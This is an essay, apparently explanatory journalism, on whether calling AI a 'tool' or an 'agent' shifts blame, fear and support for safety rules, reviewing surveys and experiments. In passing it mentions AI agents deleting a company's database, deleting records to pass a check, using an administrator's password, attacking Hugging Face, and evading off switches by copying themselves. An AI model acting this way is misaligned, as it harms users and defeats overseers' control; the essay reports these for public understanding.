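The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry itself imposed the story that its products could destroy humanity. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that their warnings flatter them by implying that only a genius could build something so dangerous. He was dismayed that journalists who reported the resignation at Anthropic rarely questioned where these claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He thinks the right response is to challenge the framing of the claims rather than debate the probabilities.

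Ball is right that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting the fate of humanity. But the industry didn't invent the story of machines threatening us. Robots kill almost everyone in Čapek's 1920 play, and Wiener published his warning when computers still filled rooms. Ball acknowledges this history and accuses the companies of exploiting it. How much attention the threat deserves, though, depends on whether the chance of AI killing everyone is closer to one in ten or one in a billion, much more than on who framed the subject or how carefully they did it.

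A description that suits a company can still be accurate. Ladder makers print warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the danger of falling is real. To find out whether AI agents act in ways their makers didn't intend, we have to look at what they do. If a company benefits from a claim, that is a good reason to check it against outside evidence, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

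In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Hiltzik, 2026), Michael Hiltzik told readers to worry about the humans rather than the machines, because everything people attribute to AI comes down at some level to human activity. He argued that the agents in the incidents had remained under the control of their handlers, who had encouraged the agents' behaviour and stopped paying attention. He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who lists "thinking" and "understanding" among the field's misleading metaphors and blames the humans who failed to make the tests safe.

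Mitchell may well be right about the blame, but Hiltzik is too quick to infer control from blame. If a man leaves his gate open and his dog bites the postman, the man is responsible because he did not have the dog under control. The postman has good reason to worry about both of them. Hiltzik's better argument is about forecasts. He cites Michael Vermeer of the Rand Corporation, a research institute, who describes predictions of extinction as prophecies because each one depends on untestable assumptions. This objection is serious, and it would apply equally to a forecast that called AI a tool throughout.

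The word "tool" can also protect companies. If a tool's user is responsible for its effects, the maker can blame the user when something goes wrong. American gun makers have had legal protection of this kind since 2005, when Congress barred most lawsuits against them over crimes people commit with their guns. After an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, people who saw the agent as a power tool mostly blamed Jer Crane, the customer, rather than the companies that had supplied the software.

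A company can also try the opposite defence. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, mention Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. In 2024, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. A company can therefore try to avoid responsibility by calling its AI either a tool or an agent, but a court can reject both defences.

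A more impressive name does not necessarily make people more cautious either. At the United Nations in September, President Trump proposed saying "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and told the leaders there that whoever wins it, wins. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) attributes both the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype to the same broken metaphors. Trump's speech supports part of this view, since he used the grander term as a reason to go faster.

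### Does the wording move the blame?

Small changes in grammar can affect whom readers hold responsible. Petersen and Almor describe an experiment in which people read one of two accounts of the same restaurant accident. Some read that a Mrs. Smith toppled a candle and set the tablecloth on fire, while others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth caught fire. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Another team has since reproduced this result. If the effect also applies to AI, readers should assign AI more of the blame when headlines make it the subject.

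To test this, Petersen and Almor wrote two versions of a story about a chatbot called Dr. A.I., made by a company called Health A.I. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew" about its users, but made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. In the tool version, the company had designed Dr. A.I. to give advice based on the company's data, and the program generated the recommendation. In both, several people ended up in hospital and one died. Petersen and Almor excluded students who didn't finish or couldn't remember the story, which left 122. Each student rated how responsible the company, the AI and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

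| Average responsibility | Agent wording | Tool wording |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

These averages barely differ. But Petersen and Almor caution against relying on them, because the answers clustered at a few values. For the AI, the most common ratings were 0, 50 and 100, as if some students thought a machine can't be responsible for anything and others thought it could be entirely responsible. Petersen and Almor therefore used a method designed for ranked answers, which also accounted for how much experience with AI each student reported.

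In the experiment, the effect of the wording on how responsible students held the AI depended on their experience with AI (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). Students with little experience held it more responsible after reading the agent version than after the tool version, but students with more experience did not. If experience made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 3% of the time, so this is reasonable but far from conclusive evidence from one small study. "More experience" is also relative, because the median student rated their own experience at 10 out of 100, so the experiment can't show how engineers would respond.

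Research on robots has found a similar pattern. Factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when they read that "Paul" waits patiently during the lunch break than when they read that "UR-5" switches to idle mode. A later study with technology students found no such effect. Petersen and Almor suspect that people who already have an idea of how a machine works depend less on the description, though they note that the two robot studies used somewhat different methods.

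Petersen and Almor conclude that everyone held the company less responsible after reading the agent version, and that this effect was greater among the more experienced students. This result is more important to critics of agent language because it would support their fear that such language excuses the makers. But the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher with the agent wording. And because the statistical model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, its overall figure for that effect applies only to one particular level of experience. The evidence that wording shifts blame away from companies is therefore weaker than their conclusion suggests.

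Whichever version they read, students on average held the company about 20 points more responsible than the AI. Both versions ended with the families preparing a lawsuit against Health A.I., which may have reminded readers that the company could be made to pay. Carro and Lagnado's participants likewise blamed a careless developer heavily while also blaming the AI, so people evidently can blame one without blaming the other less.

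The experiment also doesn't show whether agent language makes AI seem more dangerous. Dr. A.I. gave bad advice by mistake, and nobody in the story had to believe it was pursuing a goal at the patients' expense. Petersen and Almor cite earlier research in which health leaflets were more persuasive when the wording made a virus the active party, although presumably no reader thought a virus has a mind. The same might be true of warnings about AI, but an experiment about a chatbot's mistaken advice on a cold can't show whether it is.

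### Friends, brains and the occasional wolf

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and explain their answer. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, surveying a new group of about 1,000 people in most months, and sorted the answers into 20 kinds of comparison. The most common were a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%) and a brain (10%), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%).

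So only one in ten people compared AI to a tool in this narrow sense, even though a question about how AI works encourages mechanical answers. The share is higher if tools include other things people use, such as computers, search engines and libraries. Still, the public had no single picture of AI for journalists to correct or companies to exploit. One person compared it to a fairy godmother and another to a tame wolf, which is "really cool" but could be dangerous.

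Cheng and colleagues then measured how human-like each comparison was. A language model estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" sounds natural, so a teacher counts as human-like. The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% over the period. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant and less often to a computer or a search engine. A separate warmth score rose by 41%, and a competence score fell by 8%.

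The journalist Chad Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that describing AI in human terms can exaggerate the threat. Cheng's results suggest that it more often downplays the threat. Human-like comparisons tended to be warmer, and people who made them tended to trust AI slightly more. Trust was more strongly linked to warmth and competence than to human-likeness, which makes sense because human comparisons can also be unfavorable. The few people who compared AI to a thief, for example, trusted it much less.

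Women's comparisons were more human-like than men's but less warm, and women trusted AI less. Older people also made more human-like comparisons than younger people, but they trusted AI more. So to tell whether someone who thinks of AI as a kind of person is afraid of it, we would also need to know what kind of person they have in mind.

These results don't show that the comparisons cause the trust, since someone who already trusts a chatbot may call it a friend for that reason. The pronoun test measures likeness to a human being, which isn't the same as pursuing a goal. "It" suits both a wolf and an AI system that deletes records to pass a check, though both have goals. When Cheng's participants answered, two years before the incidents of 2026, most people knew AI as something that answers questions.

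Shevlin's warning that people who see AI as a tool will underestimate it therefore remains untested, as does the opposite claim that the word "rogue" makes them overestimate it. To test both, researchers could give people the same account of an incident and change only the words for the system and what it did. Some people would read that a rogue agent escaped, others that an AI system got past its restrictions, and others that a company's software accessed the internet without permission. Researchers could then ask each group how likely such a system is to do serious harm, and compare the answers with what engineers know about it to find out which words mislead people as well as which alarm them.

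### Whether extinction stories distract from other harms

Hiltzik also argued that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI is already doing, such as lost jobs and the environmental damage from data centres. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes a common version of this argument, which holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so draws attention away from present problems. The success of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did increase investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone cared less about biased software or fraud. The paper grants that technology executives can distract from current harms when they oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead.

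It is easier to test whether readers are distracted. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

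People who read about existential risk became somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms mostly didn't fall, as it should have if the stories had distracted them. In the first experiment, they rated AI's ability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher than the control group did. The third experiment only weakly supported this increase.

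One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought the immediate harms would have less impact if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi added that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

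Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about the same, though everyone dying seems much worse than people losing their jobs. Perhaps some participants thought of the existential risks as a kind of serious disruption, or couldn't express the difference on a scale that stops at ten.

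The experiments compared stories about a catastrophe with other stories or with no story. They did not compare two descriptions of the same facts, so they can't settle the argument about "tool" and "agent". People also answered a single survey, in which they could express as much concern as they liked about every kind of harm. A parliamentary committee, however, can hold only a limited number of hearings, and an agency that hires ten people to test whether AI can escape human control may have no money left to hire ten more to investigate fraud.

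For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to government agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented. To test that, someone would have to compare hearings, grants and news coverage from before and after a wave of warnings like the one in September 2026, to see whether work on fraud, bias and jobs shrank or the total simply grew.

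## From seeing a threat to supporting safety rules

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments in which Janet Pauketat and three colleagues tested whether seeing AI as an agent raises support for safety measures. They gave 2,702 American adults different descriptions of the same machine, then asked all of them about both danger and rules. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

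### An assistant called Corion

Corion is an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In Experiment 1, about half of the 254 participants read that it could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently of others. In their example, a breeze cooled the room, and Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. It kept reading about the world for a long time. The other participants read that Corion could never turn itself on, so it stayed off until somebody had a new calculation for it.

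All participants then read about Corion's bad day at work. Its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, while all its colleagues could stop. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how capable Corion was of things such as controlling itself and deciding its own goals. They also rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that robots and AIs in general may be harmful to people, and how strongly they supported bans on developing certain kinds of advanced AI.

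In Experiment 2, the researchers described Corion's sentience, meaning its capacity to sense and feel, but not its autonomy. Some participants read that the breeze gave Corion intense pleasure, and others read that Corion felt nothing. In Experiments 3 and 4, the researchers combined the texts to describe Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

The table shows how each description affected the ratings. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

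| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher (p = 0.025) | No clear effect (p = 0.335) | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Not tested | Higher (p = 0.011) | Higher (p = 0.016) |
| 3 | 741 | Higher (p = 0.001) | No clear effect (p = 0.401) | No clear effect (p = 0.822) | Lower (p = 0.037) |
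| 4 | 1,451 | Higher (p = 0.043) | No clear effect (p = 0.936) | No clear effect (p = 0.230) | No clear effect (p = 0.869) |

In all three experiments that varied autonomy, people who read about an autonomous Corion thought AI was more harmful but were not measurably more willing to ban it.

Sentience had no consistent effect. In Experiment 2, readers who learned that Corion had feelings saw AI as more harmful and supported bans more strongly. In Experiment 3, the same information lowered support for bans, and in Experiment 4 it changed neither rating. One explanation Pauketat and colleagues offer is that ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and changed what people were reading about AI.

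Their other explanation is that readers take feelings as a sign of autonomy. Readers in Experiment 2 weren't told whether Corion was autonomous, and those who read that it could feel rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. Readers in the later experiments were told, so they didn't have to guess. This could explain why sentience stopped affecting perceived harm, but it doesn't explain the results on bans, since autonomy had no clear effect on those. Neither of the two results on bans has a p-value far below 0.05, and they point in opposite directions, so chance may well have played a part.

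### How large the effect is

In Experiment 1, the autonomous version raised perceived harm by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Pauketat and colleagues also report this effect as d = 0.28, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individual ratings vary).

To see what this means for actual people, suppose we pick one reader of each version at random and compare their ratings. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the difference between two such readers also follows a bell curve. Its average is d, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variation of the two readers adds up (1 + 1 = 2). The chance that the reader of the autonomous version gives the higher rating is therefore

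Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.28 / 1.414) = Φ(0.198) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. So in about 58 of 100 such pairs, the reader of the autonomous version sees AI as more harmful, and in the other 42 it is the other way round. If the text had no effect, the split would be 50 to 50.

For Experiment 4, the paper gives a different measure, partial eta squared (η²), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the autonomy text explains. It was 0.003. With two groups of about equal size, we can convert it:

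d ≈ 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²)) = 2 × √(0.003 / 0.997) ≈ 0.11

Φ(0.11 / 1.414) ≈ 0.53

That is 53 pairs in 100. Experiment 4 was by far the largest of the four, so its estimate deserves the most weight.

This effect is very small, given that readers clearly took in the text. In Experiment 1, those who read the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 74.7 on average, compared with 11.6 among the others. People can evidently go from seeing a machine as hardly an agent to seeing it as very much one while becoming only slightly more worried about AI.

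### Why support for bans did not rise

Participants who saw AI as more harmful tended to favour bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 in the four experiments. The experiments found that autonomy raised perceived harm but not that it raised support for bans, perhaps because the second effect was too small to detect. Suppose the whole correlation in Experiment 4 is causal, so that raising perceived harm by one standard deviation raises support for bans by 0.58 standard deviations. The autonomy text raised perceived harm by only 0.11, so it should have raised support for bans by about 0.06. An experiment with 1,451 people would detect an effect that small only about one time in five.

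We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether describing a machine as autonomous has no effect on support for bans or a tiny one. But if it changed support by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation, Experiment 4 would probably have detected it.

The questions about bans also fit the story poorly. They included a ban on developing sentience in AI and a ban on "AI-enhanced humans". A reader uneasy about an assistant that sets its own goals has no particular reason to change her mind about people with computer implants. None of the questions covered measures she might want, such as testing, independent standards or an off switch.

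Corion isn't much of a threat, either. It reads about the weather, harms nobody and has an unfair boss. Readers of the autonomous version in Experiment 1 also agreed more that AIs deserve decent treatment, and this effect (d = 0.44) was larger than the one on perceived harm. Some of them may have felt too sorry for Corion to support banning similar AIs. An assistant that used an administrator's password, like the one at the veterinary clinics, might have affected them differently.

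Pauketat and colleagues report excluding 114 people from the "neither" group in Experiment 4 for failing the attention check, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 14. They recruited 1,530 people, lost 13 to a technical error and analysed 1,451, which leaves 66 exclusions. The other three groups, which lost between 9 and 22 people each, account for 52 of those. If the "neither" group had really lost 114, it would contain only its more careful readers and would no longer be comparable with the others.

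### Robots that can refuse

An earlier experiment did find an effect on support for robotics research. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as more threatening, viewed them more negatively, and was more opposed to robotics research.

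The two studies differ in many ways, including that the robots in the video had bodies, the Corion texts described only an assistant, and chatbots were far less familiar in 2017. The most interesting difference is that the robots could refuse an order, whereas Corion changed its goal without having been told not to. A dog that wanders off to sniff a hedge is choosing its own actions, and its owner may not mind. If it ignores her when she calls, she will probably want it on a lead. If people react to machines in the same way, disobedience may matter more to them than agency does. The two studies can't confirm this, because no experiment in either of them varied disobedience separately from independence.

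It is also unclear what the viewers feared. Złotowski and colleagues measured threats to human identity and distinctiveness, and also "realistic" threats, which combined jobs, resources and safety. Both kinds of threat statistically accounted for the opposition to research, and the realistic threats were often the stronger factor. A robot that needs no supervision can replace the supervisor as well as the worker, so some viewers may have opposed the research because they expected autonomous robots to take more jobs, without expecting them to hurt anyone. In that case, seeing a machine as an agent would raise support for restrictions through fear of job losses rather than fear of autonomous harm.

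### Who wants stricter rules

Surveys cover a wider range of safety measures and show which attitudes go with support for them, though they can't show what causes that support. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) presents the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 3,500 Americans, conducted in one round in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2023, 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans and 69% supported banning sentient AI.

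Support for these bans was therefore high in 2023, three years before the incidents of 2026. That year, people gave current language models only moderate ratings for having purposes, averaging 41.6 out of 100 for deciding their own goals, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 44.1 for seeking power. People could consistently hold both views because the proposed bans were about future systems.

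Americans also became more worried about AI between 2021 and 2023 without any clear change in whether they thought it had intentions. The share who thought AI may harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%, and the share who thought it may harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating for whether AI has intentions was about 4 in 2023, not significantly different from 2021. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and people did come to see AI as more analytical and a little more emotional. But a growing belief that AI has intentions doesn't seem to explain why they became more worried.

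Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues used answers from 1,099 of these people to test which attitudes predict support for slowing AI down and for bans (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 2025). Each figure below compares people who differ in one attitude but are alike in the others and in characteristics such as age, income and politics. For example, people whose perceived risk is one standard deviation higher support bans more strongly, by 0.59 standard deviations on average.

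| Attitude | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as risky | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trusts government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trusts AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trusts AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support for safety rules. Respondents rated it by saying how much they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, or may harm them, people in the United States or future generations. None of these statements separates misuse from autonomous harm, so the result shows only that people who fear AI more tend to support rules more, not which kind of harm they fear.

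On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy. But people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and those kinds of trust go with less support. Among people who trust the companies and the technology to the same degree, those who trust the government more also support the policies more. This makes sense, because someone who worries about AI has more reason to want regulation if they think regulators are competent.

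It may not hold everywhere, though. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, again found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk, and also among those who knew more about it. But support did not depend on trust in government, trust in technology firms or political ideology. The researchers asked whether AI "requires regulation", which is much milder than a ban, and people may not need much trust in their government to agree.

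Americans have little confidence in the government to regulate AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), in February only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in it to do so effectively, and 67% had not too much or none. Yet Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many people evidently want more regulation even though they doubt the government will do it well. This may be because they think the alternative is leaving it to the companies, and 59% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

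### Wanting rules and wanting them stricter

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) examines how fear of losing control of AI relates to support for rules, using a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. About 70% agreed somewhat or strongly that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and 90% wanted legal requirements for AI.

The researchers used a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of survey answers connected by arrows. The probabilities for each answer depend on the answers whose arrows point to it. A computer searches for the arrangement of arrows that best fits the data without becoming too complicated, and researchers can then work out how well one answer predicts another. For example, they can calculate how likely someone is to want legal requirements if she fears that AI will become uncontrollable.

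Fear of uncontrollable AI seems to have affected support for legal requirements mainly through people's views on whether the European Union's AI rules, then still a proposal, were strict enough. The fear explained 87.7% of the variation in those views. The views mattered most to whether people wanted legal requirements, explaining 32.9% of the variation, while the fear itself explained only 0.4%.

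Among people who strongly feared uncontrollable AI, 47.8% thought the European rules were not strict enough, compared with 16.5% of those who strongly disagreed that AI would become uncontrollable. But most people wanted legal requirements of some kind, whatever they thought of the rules' strictness. The share was 93.4% among those who found the rules not strict enough, 92.2% among those who found them appropriate, and 72.9% among those who found them too strict. If we assume that fear affects support only through the judgement about strictness, these figures imply support of about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful.

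Almost everybody already wanted rules, so fear could add little to that support. It had a much greater effect on how strict people wanted the rules to be. This suggests that a poll that measures only whether people support regulation could miss most of the effect that believing AI is uncontrollable has on their opinions.

However, the network doesn't prove that fear comes first. Cremaschi and colleagues prevented the program from drawing certain arrows, such as from opinions about AI to age or politics, and the survey covered only three days. Someone may become more afraid because they already think the rules are weak. Also, "uncontrollable" doesn't have to mean that AI has goals.

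### Different fears, the same rule

People can support an AI safety rule for reasons unrelated to whether AI can act as an agent. Suppose a proposed law would require independent experts to test powerful AI systems before they are sold. A nurse supports it because she is afraid that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. An accountant hopes it will slow AI down enough for him to keep his job until he retires. A shopkeeper has read about technology companies and doesn't trust them to test their own products. Their neighbour thinks an AI system might deceive its makers and escape. All four would tell a pollster that they support testing, but only the neighbour's reason depends on believing that AI can be an agent.

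All these motives are common enough to matter. Most people in September's Quinnipiac poll were more worried about misuse than about autonomous agents, and 86% supported independent standards for AI. In a CBS News poll in May, 65% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting automation as a threat to jobs increased support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology.

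People who use AI can also want rules for it. Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026, and 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. In the same survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool. Even if everyone who had never used one wanted strict regulation, at least 43% of users must have wanted it too, and at most 35% of users can have preferred minimal regulation.

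Those figures include people who have tried a chatbot once. Among people who use AI every day, 48% were worried about it, compared with 50% of all adults. Daily use may still make people like AI more, or stop them wanting rules for other reasons, but it doesn't seem to make them much less worried. This fits the energy experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, in which good news about AI reduced support for environmental rules only slightly.

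Many of the rules people want are about what humans let AI decide. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About three quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to judge people. Katherine Ognyanova, who helped write the report, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things." People can want these rules whether or not they think AI has goals.

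### Rules that may depend on seeing an agent

Some measures that seem to make sense only if AI can act against people's wishes are very popular. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute is an advocacy group that paid for the poll and chose the questions, so the results need some caution. In the survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

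These results are weaker evidence than they seem that voters believe machines can act as agents. Machines that nobody considers agents, such as escalators, also have emergency stop buttons. In the same poll, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 30% wanted the off switch without being more concerned than excited. It is also hard to oppose a safety device that has no downside. The statement about Congress combines two claims, so voters who accepted only one could not say so.

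The institute also made voters choose between policies, which is a better test because each choice means giving something up. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When standards weren't an option, the same voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. So someone who favours a ban in one question may want safeguards more and see the ban as second best. This is another reason to be careful with the Corion results. If reading about an autonomous machine increased people's support for safeguards, questions only about bans could easily have missed it.

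But the choice doesn't show what people wanted the safeguards for. The option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing people from using AI to create bioweapons and preventing AI from evading human control. The first is misuse and the second could be autonomous harm, so the nurse and the neighbour would both have picked this option.

Believing that AI can be an agent probably matters more when somebody has to decide what a rule requires. An inspector who thinks of AI as a tool will check whether it gives dangerous instructions to a person who asks for them. One who thinks it may be an agent will also check whether it behaves differently when it detects no sign of being watched. They would also disagree about off switches. AI Policy Institute points out that "off switch" can mean controlling access to the chips that run AI, cutting off access to a particular model, or cutting the power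 to a data centre. Being able to cut the power is enough if the machine will never try to prevent it, but if it might, engineers first have to make sure that it can't disable the switch or copy itself to another computer.

The same belief affects which systems people think the law should cover. In the institute's poll, 71% of voters supported mandatory safety testing before release. If misuse by customers is the only danger, testing just before release makes sense, since customers can't misuse a system they don't have. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was still testing them. A law against releasing untested AI would not by itself have prevented that attack, and people who think of AI only as a tool may see no reason to ask for a stronger law.
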